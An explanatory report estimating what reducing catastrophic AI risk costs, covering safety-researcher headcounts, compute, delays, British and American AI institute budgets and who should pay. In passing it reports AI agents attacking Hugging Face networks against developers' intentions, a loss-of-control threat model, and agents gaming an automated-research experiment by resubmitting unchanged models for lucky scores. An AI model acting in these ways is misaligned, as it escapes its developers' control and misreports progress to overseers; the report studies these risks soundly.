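# What it would cost to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, compared with defence and climate budgets, and who should pay

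## What the money pays for

Reducing the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe takes people, computers and money. Universities, charities, government institutes and AI developers all do some of this safety work, which includes research, testing, security and oversight. Estimates of what it costs, or should cost, range from the payroll of a small research field to a noticeable share of national income. They differ partly because people disagree about the danger and partly because each estimate counts different things. Readers need to know what an estimate counts before they can compare it with a defence or climate budget or decide who should pay.

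### The risk, and the disagreement about it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI kills very many people, or everyone, through misuse or loss of control. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the economist Charles Jones gives an AI-engineered virus in the wrong hands as an example of misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. The tendency need not involve malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The fear is that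 a far more capable system could pursue a wrong goal just as competently.

Some experts think this could end in human extinction; others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because they failed at long tasks. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer without anyone noticing at first, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* is more sceptical, and argues that such events are a cybersecurity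 problem for anyone outside model development and high-level policy. The break-ins show that agents can act against their developers' intentions on real networks, but not that people would be unable to stop such a system, which is the point in dispute.

### Five kinds of cost

Researchers' salaries are the easiest cost to estimate. The estimate is the number of full-time equivalent researchers multiplied by pay and overheads per person. Payroll figures can still be misleading. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow. A transfer like that barely changes the wage bill, but the company gives up research that would make its systems more powerful.

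Safety experiments also need computing power. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, can use its chips to serve customers, do capability research or do safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) stresses that all three draw on the same stock. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from the newsletter thezvi, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Each percentage point of that capacity used for safety would be worth about $8 billion over the life of the contracts.

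Money would also go to outside testing and audits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that government agencies or licensed independent bodies test models, and that independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees. The costs include the evaluators' pay, their computing power and the time engineers spend answering their questions. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes a trust gap caused by some evaluators' close ties to the industry and the investors and funders they share with it. A cheap audit funded by the company may therefore be worth less than a more expensive one funded from a public budget.

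Security against theft and misuse is a separate expense. A thief's main target would be a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. With a copy, the thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software with its own. OpenAI has built a system called Control Room, which according to Inc. Russia tracks the computing jobs that models run inside the company and can stop them quickly. A company would buy some of this protection anyway to keep its trade secrets, so how much of the cost to count as safety spending is a judgement call.

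The last cost is the income a company loses when it delays or withholds a model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards. Spending continues during such a delay. According to *האזהרות מפני ה־AI מציפות את השאלה*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes on who would pay for a slowdown, developers commit to computing, buildings and staff long before a product earns anything, while rivals use the delay to sign contracts and hire researchers.

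No public accounts price all five items for one company, but a rough calculation can compare two of them. Suppose the engineers who moved at Anthropic number 150 and cost $1 million each a year, for a total of $150 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by thezvi, so six weeks of sales come to nearly $7.8 billion. If the delay lost the company just 2% of those sales, the lost revenue would be about as much as the engineers' pay for the year. The loss could be smaller, since existing models go on selling, or much larger if big customers left for good. Revenue is also not profit, and the adjusted operating margin that quarter was 11%. Still, an estimate that counts only salaries would miss a cost that could easily be larger.

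The cost of a delay also depends on whose losses are counted. If Anthropic's customers switch to a rival for two months, Anthropic loses revenue but society loses little. If all developers slow down together, none of them loses customers to a competitor, but everyone waits longer for whatever benefits the new models would have brought. A company's estimate of what a delay would cost therefore can't be used unadjusted in a national budget.

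Gan's model suggests that delay does a lot for safety, although its inputs are a scenario and not data. It assumes that three companies race through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making each company put a quarter of its computing power into safety research lowers that chance to 53.6%. A rule binding all three that stretches the same period to 69 months lowers it to 4.1%, mainly because safety knowledge has more time to build up before the strongest systems arrive. The exact percentages are not reliable, but if the ranking is even roughly right, the salary-only estimate leaves out what may be the most effective measure and one of the most expensive.

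### Why companies may buy too little safety

Economists have a standard reason to expect underspending on safety research, because much of what it produces is close to a public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they paid, so each has a reason to let others pay. If one company publishes a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, its competitors get the method free, and the people it protects also benefit without paying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that primary research has high upfront costs and large spillovers, which is the usual argument for public grants. But some safety work, such as training a chatbot to refuse rude requests, mostly improves the company's own product.

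The harm is largely an externality, meaning that it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-generated intimate images, where the victim bears the damage and the price of the software does not reflect it. Unlike ordinary pollution, a catastrophe would also hit the company responsible, which might be expected to make companies careful.

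*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why it might not. In that paper's model, the catastrophe hits every competitor equally, whoever deploys first. A company deciding whether to go first or let a rival do so faces the same loss either way, so only the prize for winning affects its choice, and even a much larger catastrophe deters nobody. Gan's model is less bleak, because each company counts the danger that its own speed adds to its own business, though it ignores the danger to its rivals. With three companies, each one weighs about a third of the industry's expected loss and none of the loss to the rest of humanity. The two papers differ on whether a company believes that its own restraint would make the world any safer. Jones, in the Gilson interview, thinks the laboratories mostly reason that it would not, and he calls their position a classic prisoner's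 dilemma.

A developer that holds back a model for more testing also risks losing market share to less careful competitors, and when one company cuts its testing, others come under pressure to do the same. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they all end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions hardly change. Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence, because its stock-market filing, in thezvi's reading, makes clear that it will not slow development unless the whole industry does, yet weeks later it delayed a training run on its own. The six-week delay was a real sacrifice for a newly listed company, but it is very short compared with the years that separate the fast and slow paths in Gan's model.

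### What the market already rewards

There is a serious case that companies have enough reason to be careful. Customers avoid products that embarrass them, scandals invite regulation, and courts can award damages. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that safe AI may be somewhat profitable if the market or fear of costly regulation demands it, but warns that racing may distort the calculation. Safety can also be a product. Newcomer reports that founders of technology start-ups already use the latest models to find security holes in their own systems, in one case to partly replace expensive consultants.

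Tsoy (2026) works through the argument formally in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is fined or loses reputation. An agency that invests in a safer chatbot has lower costs, sells more and takes business from the others. Competition therefore drives the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

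However, the frontier developer, which is the supplier in this setting, may spend too little on safety, because the fees it negotiates return to it only part of what its safety work is worth to everyone else. Tsoy also restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophes. The market argument is strong for mistakes that customers see every week, because they can punish the company and it does better next time. A disaster that happens once and kills millions leaves no chance for that correction, and no company could pay for the harm, so the argument is weak for the risks that most concern this report.

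### The value of a statistical life

If companies will not buy enough safety, a government needs some way to judge how much is enough. The usual tool is the value of a statistical life, which measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not what a particular person's life is worth. The standard example comes from *Mortality Risk Valuation*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Suppose 100,000 people say they would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. That reduction would prevent one death among them on average, though nobody knows whose. Together they would pay $10 million for it, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

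The $100 in this example is each person's willingness to pay, the most they would give up for the smaller risk. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* has a similar example with $50 per person, which would lower the value to $5 million. Economists estimate the real figure from surveys or from people's behavior, such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs or what buyers spend on smoke detectors and safer cars. US federal agencies generally use about $10 million.

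By this method, an AI programme that cut by 1 in 100,000 the chance that all 300 million people in a country die would avert 3,000 expected deaths and, at $10 million each, be worth up to $30 billion. Because such a small change in probability is worth so much, estimates of worthwhile spending can far exceed actual budgets. The method is less reliable for catastrophic risks, though. EPA notes that its rules typically reduce a person's risk by small amounts, up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. People's choices about smoke detectors are weak evidence of what they would give up to avoid a large risk of death, or of how much they think the loss of all future generations would add to the harm.

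### Who should pay

A policy passes the cost-benefit test when its total benefits exceed its total costs, so that the winners could in principle compensate the losers. It can pass whether or not they do, and regardless of who bears the cost. Deciding who should pay requires a principle of fairness, and the three in common use give different answers for the main candidates.

| Principle | Developers | Users | States | Donors |
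|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever creates the risk pays | Pay most, according to the danger each adds | Pay for misuse, and for demand that fuels the race | Pay for danger from their own AI projects; otherwise collect from developers | Owe nothing as donors |
| Whoever benefits pays | Pay for the security and trust they gain | Pay for the safer product | Pay most, since safety protects whole populations | Owe only what other citizens owe |
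| Whoever can best afford it pays | Pay heavily if large and well funded, little if small | Rich users pay more than poor ones | Rich states pay more than poor ones | The wealthiest pay a good deal |

The first principle gives developers a reason to add less danger, because they pay for what they add. But it requires measuring that danger, which nobody can yet do well. Making the beneficiaries pay avoids the measurement but recreates the public-good problem between states, since each can hope that another will fund the work. It also can't collect from people not yet born, who may have the most to gain. Ability to pay is the easiest principle to apply. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, so both this principle and the first would have the largest developers pay.

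None of the three determines who ultimately bears the cost, which economists call its incidence. A developer that pays a safety levy may take it out of profits, or raise its prices and pass part of it to users. EPA observes that the costs of environmental rules reach people more often as higher prices than as higher taxes. A charge that Parliament or Congress aims at a few rich companies could fall partly on a small business that pays for a monthly AI subscription.

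## How many researchers there are and what more would cost

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, gives the most detailed recent headcount for estimating payroll. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked in technical safety research, meaning work that tests AI systems, studies their inner workings or tries to make them behave as intended. About 500 more worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's 2022 count was 300 technical staff and 100 others.

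### How the author counted

The author listed the organisations known to work on AI safety and made an educated guess at how many people did safety work at each, based on its staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications. The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs, an average of nine each. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40 and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, with 31. Many of the others are university groups of ten people or fewer.

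The doubling since 2022 is less certain than it looks, because the 2025 list covers more organisations than the old one, which exaggerates the growth. The technical organisations on the new list that were active in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs rather than 300, which would make the increase 56%. But that sum uses each organisation's 2025 size, as the author's own growth model does, so it ignores hiring by organisations that already existed and understates the growth. Google DeepMind, for instance, has 30 safety researchers in the model for every year since 2010.

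The figures for policy and advocacy are weaker. Going from 100 people to 500 in three years would mean growth of 71% a year. But organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 people in the published list, so much of the increase must come from either hiring at those organisations or a more thorough search.

### Who the count leaves out

The figures for the large companies are the most doubtful. The list includes 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. One commenter was surprised that the Anthropic and DeepMind figures were so low, and another thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The author replied that the list covers teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), but conceded that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.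 A proper count of full-time equivalents (FTEs) would include that time. If 400 engineers each spent a quarter of their time on safety, they would add 100 FTEs, more than the 85 researchers listed for all three companies.

Company numbers can also change quickly. The staff transfer at Anthropic in late 2026 involves well over 100 people, compared with the 40 researchers listed for the company a year earlier. Not all of them will do research, but a count without them would omit much of what the company pays for.

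The count can also miss academics, since a professor who studies why language models give false answers may do useful safety work without belonging to an AI safety organisation. Other errors inflate the count. The original list included Apart Research, a non-profit, twice, and the author removed the duplicate after a reader noticed.

Another commenter tried to estimate the undercount from the author's revisions. The 2022 post showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 post shows more than 100 for the same year. If the author keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, there are probably more to find, and the commenter suggested that the true number might be 50–100% higher than the current figure, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. The author replied that some of the revision came from the change to fixed staff sizes and not from newly discovered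 people, which weakens the inference a little.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 may be an undercount. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* puts the number of people focused on the most important risks from advanced AI at "a few thousand". The charity's earlier estimate, which Hilton (2023) raised from 300 to 400 FTEs in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, was close to the 2022 count. The new figure isn't limited to technical research, and it isn't based on a list of organisations, so nobody can check it line by line. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count by organisation for 2026.

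For estimating costs, 600 is a reasonable low figure for the number of technical researchers, and 1,200 is a plausible higher one. A figure of 3,000 is adequate for everyone working on the problem, including people in non-technical jobs.

### What one researcher costs

Public evidence on the full cost of a researcher, with overheads and computing included, is thin.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced human researchers $150 an hour in an experiment on automating safety research, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. That comes to $300,000 for a 2,000-hour working year, excluding computing and an employer's overheads. Temporary work often pays more per hour than a permanent job, so this is only a rough guide to salaries.

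FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to at least 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If the whole sum went on 30 researchers, each would cost $1 million if the money lasted one year, or about $330,000 per year if it lasted three. Neither figure is the cost of a researcher alone, because the money also pays for a new governance team, more than 20 fellows a year and a series of conferences.

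Estimating the cost per researcher from a government institute's budget has the same problem, because the budget may also cover grants to outside teams and access to large computers. Frontier developers don't publish what a safety researcher costs them. The $1 million a year assumed earlier for Anthropic's transferred engineers is a guess at pay and overheads, and computing could easily double it. If a company gave a researcher $1.5 million a year for experiments and a high-end chip cost $3 an hour to rent, the researcher could keep 57 chips running all year. That is plenty for work on small models but very little for training a large one.

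### The bill for 10,000 researchers

Employing 10,000 researchers at $500,000 each would cost $5 billion a year. The $500,000 would cover a well-paid non-profit researcher with modest computing needs. At $250,000 each, which is closer to costs at a university or in a country with lower wages, the total would be $2.5 billion. At $2 million each, which would allow for heavy computing, it would be $20 billion.

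| People | At $250,000 each | At $500,000 each | At $2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (the 2025 technical count) | $150 million | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| 1,200 (if the count missed half) | $300 million | $600 million | $2.4 billion |
| 3,000 (a few thousand) | $750 million | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |
| 10,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |

These calculations use a fixed cost per researcher, but hiring so many people would probably raise it. Most candidates have skills that capability teams also want, so employers would have to outbid those teams. Existing staff would then get the higher pay too. If average pay rose by $100,000, a workforce of 10,000 would cost another $1 billion a year.

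The computing assumption affects the total more than anything else in the table. Raising it from $500,000 to $2 million per researcher adds $15 billion, three times the original bill. Employing 10,000 people to test safety methods on the largest models would therefore cost a government far more than employing the same number to write policy and run small experiments.

### How long the hiring would take

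The number of technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025 on the author's figures, which is growth of 26% a year. Growing from 600 to 10,000 researchers takes just over four doublings, so at that rate it would take about twelve years, until around 2037. At the author's fitted growth rate of 21%, it would take nearly 15 years. If the field really grew by only 56% in three years, it would take about 19. Even starting from 1,200 researchers, it would take about nine years at 26% a year.

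Reaching 10,000 researchers in five years would require growth of 76% a year. Single organisations can grow that fast. FAR.AI planned to double its research team in one year, and if the whole field doubled every year, it would pass 10,000 in a little over four years. But a team of 15 needs only 15 recruits to double, while the field would need about 5,000 in its last year of doubling, and half of its researchers would then be newcomers. At 26% growth, newcomers would make up about a fifth of the field, leaving far more people who know enough to supervise them.

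A larger budget might not produce results quickly, because some donors already have money set aside and can't find enough people to spend it on. More funding for doctoral students and fellowships would eventually help, but a student who starts in 2027 won't be leading a research team in 2028. Hiring experienced people from capability research is faster but more expensive, although anyone who thinks capability research is moving too fast would count the capability team's loss as a benefit.

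Capability research is growing too, and one commenter on the 2025 count suggested that its workforce was expanding by 30–40% a year. At 35%, it would be nearly 37 times larger after twelve years, while safety research growing at 26% a year would be 16 times larger. Safety research could then have its 10,000 researchers and still be less than half as large, relative to capability research, as it is today.

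### Whether 10,000 is the right number

Ten thousand is a round number chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Nobody appears to have worked out how many researchers the problem requires.

The nearest attempt to estimate how many researchers AI safety needs is a list of comparisons in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, written by its author in reply to a reader. It puts the Human Genome Project at about 3,000 researchers, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine at about 2,000, and the ITER fusion experiment at about 2,000 engineers and scientists. It puts CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, at about 3,000 researchers on site and another 15,000 collaborators elsewhere. The author concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. The figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough at best.

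Even with perfect figures, the comparison would prove little. The author admitted that possible examples range from Isaac Newton, working alone on gravity, to the Apollo programme, which involved some 400,000 people. The list also consists mostly of projects that succeeded. Plenty of large research efforts have failed, and a list of those would suggest that a few thousand people are not enough. Another commenter accepted that a few thousand might be enough but thought having too few people was much worse than having too many, which is a sensible reason to aim high but doesn't establish a target.

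To work out properly how many researchers are needed, we would divide the work left by the time available. The genome project could do this because its managers knew roughly how many letters of DNA they had to read and how fast their machines could read them. In AI safety, both numbers are unknown. If the remaining work came to 20,000 researcher-years and the world had ten years, it would need 2,000 researchers. With only four years it would need 5,000, and if the work were also five times harder, 25,000. Experts' estimates of both the work and the time vary by more than they do in these examples.

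Division also assumes that people can share the work evenly. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and an important idea may come from one person whom recruiters couldn't have identified in advance. Hiring more researchers also won't stop companies racing each other, and in Gan's model slowing that race helped far more than extra research did. The number of researchers needed therefore depends on what governments do about the speed of development.

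### Replacing researchers with computing

The twelve-year timetable assumes that people do the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of researchers holds back alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, because there are many more promising ideas than people to try them. They built AI agents to do some of the work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents, nine copies of its Claude model, spent 800 hours in total on one problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher. The agents recovered 97% of the difference between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers in seven days. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour each, including model training. However, when Anthropic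 tried their best method on one of its own commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

Chen and colleagues ran a broader test, which Anthropic published in August 2026. The report was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version's title dropped "reliably" and added "well-characterized", which describes the result better.

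The researchers chose ten failures that existing tests can measure. Four concern honesty: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty. Two concern security: jailbreaks, where a user disguises a harmful request to get past the safeguards, and prompt injection, where the model follows instructions hidden in a document it is reading. The other four are power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and reward hacking (meeting a goal as literally stated while defeating its purpose).

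For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the model had closed, so going from 60 out of 100 to 90 counted as three-quarters. The agents could see each other's results and build on them. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers threw out any method that significantly damaged the small model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

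According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures. Their leading methods also beat the untrained models on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Both results are better evidence than a high score on the original tests, since an agent can raise a score without fixing the underlying behaviour.

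For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. The contest favoured the agents, because the humans submitted one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, which can mislead because the human figure averages six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

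A further experiment is closer to what a developer would want to buy. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Both figures cover only the ten chosen failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 agent runs. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the 39 runs produced a winning method.

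An AI agent costs far less per hour than a human researcher. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at roughly $4 an hour, excluding the chip that trains the small models. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours each would cost $960, less than the $1,200 a human researcher earns in eight hours at $150 an hour. The chip time for 150 half-hour training runs might add a few hundred dollars. At the earlier experiment's rate of $22 an hour, which includes training, one agent running day and night for a year would cost about $193,000, and 10,000 agents would cost $1.9 billion.

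But those 10,000 agents would not equal 10,000 researchers, because someone has to know whether their work is right. In both experiments, a computer could score each attempt. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much important alignment research cannot be scored this way and is hard for humans to judge. Even without trying to sabotage anything, the agents could produce a convincing case that a new system was safe, with mistakes that neither they nor the humans noticed. The developer would then deploy a dangerous system with more confidence than if it had done no research.

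The budget should therefore include the cost of checking the agents' work. A researcher who costs $500,000 a year costs $250 an hour. If ten hours of agent work need one hour of checking, the agents cost $220 and the checker $250. If they need ten hours of checking, the checker costs $2,500, and using agents saves hardly any salary. The savings are greatest where a reliable test already exists, so building more such tests would be a good use of human researchers.

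Computing costs would also rise as the problems became harder. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one chip. They expect some failures to appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and studying those will require long, expensive runs. For that kind of research, the $2 million column in the table is a better guide than $4 an hour, even if few people are paid to do it.

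Automation could still shorten the twelve years, since a developer can assign more chips to safety much faster than a university can train a researcher. But it could also speed up capability research, where Chen and colleagues expect feedback to be easier to get, so safety might fall further behind even as it speeds up. Automation would also change who can do the work. A charity can hire a good researcher, but the developers control the newest models and much of the computing, so an outside group would have to buy access or persuade them to donate it.

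## What taxpayers pay: the British and American AI institutes

Britain and the United States each use general taxation to fund a public body that tests advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute gets £60 million (about $80 million) a year, and its American counterpart gets $10 million. At $500,000 per researcher, those budgets would pay for about 160 researchers in Britain and 20 in the United States.

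### Britain's £60 million a year

The British institute's allocation was £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and is £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, according to a table published by DSIT (2025), the British government's science and technology department. Press reports often give the figure as £240 million, which is the total for the four years from 2026/27 but can be mistaken for a yearly budget or a single large grant. A Bloomberg column in Mint, for example, says the institute received £240 million in 2025 and also has an annual budget of about £66 million.

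A footnote describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations", so the plan includes no growth. With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16% less than that year's budget. The department's total research budget grows in real terms over the same period, and the institute gets about 0.4% of it. The Met Office, which forecasts the weather, gets more than five times as much as the institute in 2026/27. DSIT calls all these figures a guide and may move money between programmes.

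Much of the money pays for staff. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but the 2025 headcount of the field listed only 50 researchers there. Some of the 100 may not do safety research, and the institute may have grown since, but the gap supports the suspicion that the headcount was too low. The £66 million budget works out to £660,000 for each of 100 technical employees. That is well above what one of them costs, because the budget also covers policy and operations staff and other expenses.

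The staff test leading models before and after release. Among other things, they study how much a model can help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards resist misuse, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. They also publish Inspect, testing software that anyone can use. The institute is distributing more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

The £60 million probably leaves out an important cost, which is computing. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in two national programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme. If it had to rent that computing commercially, it would need a larger budget or have to run smaller experiments. To copy the institute for £60 million a year, another country would need to have the computers already.

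### The American centre's $10 million

The American body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

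For fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. That included $10 million for the centre that tests frontier models, according to a letter to Congress from ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and 25 other organisations. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the sum as "up to" $10 million, which makes it a maximum.

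The Trump administration asked for considerably more in fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the centre's budget growing from $11 million to $28 million. The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), puts the new total at $27 million. The totals differ because Gates and Szakal count nearly $1 million of adjustments to NIST's existing AI budget as part of the centre's increase.

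About $11 million of the new money would go on evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million on research and on publishing evaluations of frontier models. The request includes 34 new posts for AI work. The new money comes to roughly half a million dollars per post, close to the middle estimate of the cost of a researcher with modest computing needs.

In the same request, the administration proposed expanding NIST's AI centre while shrinking the agency overall, with cuts of $28 million to its work on quantum technology and $19 million to its work on biotechnology.

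### What Congress has done since

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would give the centre a permanent basis in law. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. According to Roll Call, he conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

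Nine days after the November elections, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft of the spending bill that covers NIST. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate amount for the centre. The House version gives NIST $1.3 billion, including $275 million for projects that members of Congress chose. Both totals are well above the $854 million the administration requested, which leaves room for a larger centre, but they don't show how much of the money the centre would get.

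Neither version was law at the end of November. The government was running on a stopgap that continued 2026 funding until 11 December. In mid-November, the Senate committee had not announced a date to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that Congress would have less than two weeks after its return to reach a deal. Until Congress reaches one, $10 million is the only one of these amounts that the centre can spend.

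| Amount a year | What it is | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's limit for fiscal 2026 | Continued by the stopgap |
| $20 million | Authorisation for 2027–2032 | Approved by a House committee in June |
| $27–28 million | The administration's request for 2027 | Awaiting a final spending bill |
| $100 million | Obernolte's amendment | Withdrawn |

The election may matter more for later budgets. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is too few to override a presidential veto without Republican help. He suggests putting proper funding for the centre into a bill that keeps the government running, which a president can't easily veto. But the new Congress doesn't sit until January, so the outgoing one must either settle the 2027 budget or extend the stopgap.

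The Senate committee proposed spending up to about $468 million in 2027 on the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to accelerate AI development and scientific discovery. That ceiling is 47 times the centre's current budget.

The Super Intelligence Force has no known budget. In October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) quotes a November White House statement that Trump had formally established the Force, but gives no figure for its funding or staff. It may need little money of its own if other agencies lend it people. The White House science office, which also advises the president and coordinates agencies, runs on $8 million a year and 33 staff. The centre's budget may cover some of the White House's AI work, since CNA's *US AI testing agency officials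 to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials were to move there.

### Whether general taxation should pay

General taxation suits safety work that is close to a public good, such as discovering that a model would help someone build a weapon, so that its developer can fix it. The cost per person is also tiny. Britain's £60 million comes to about 87 pence each, and the American $10 million to about three cents. Even the $5 billion a year that might employ 10,000 researchers would cost each American about $15 a year.

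The public already pays to test another profitable industry's products. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the US government's car crash tests, whose results are published. But the highway safety agency can buy any car on the market and test it without the manufacturer's consent. The British institute depends on developers for access before release, and the Mint column notes that it has no power to stop them from releasing a model. AI testers therefore need legal authority as well as public money, in case a developer refuses.

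One objection to public funding is that it subsidises companies that could easily pay. Besides testing models, the British institute gives developers expert help with safety and security that they would otherwise have to buy. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in the institute's annual budget in about ten and a half hours. Free public testing also gives companies a reason to do less testing themselves. These are good arguments for recovering the money from the industry, but weaker ones for letting each company hire its own tester, because a tester who needs the company's next contract has a reason to go easy on it.

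Public funding removes that conflict, but some ties between testers and the industry remain. The British institute's leaders and staff include people who used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some may want to go back. The institute's knowledge of the industry comes partly from them, so a ban on hiring such people would make it less useful.

An institute that is independent of companies can still face political pressure. The American centre's director lost his job in April 2026 within days of starting, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that findings that embarrass the technology industry could be altered or suppressed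 as a result. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money. Both could happen, and a larger budget would do little for the public if the results stayed secret.

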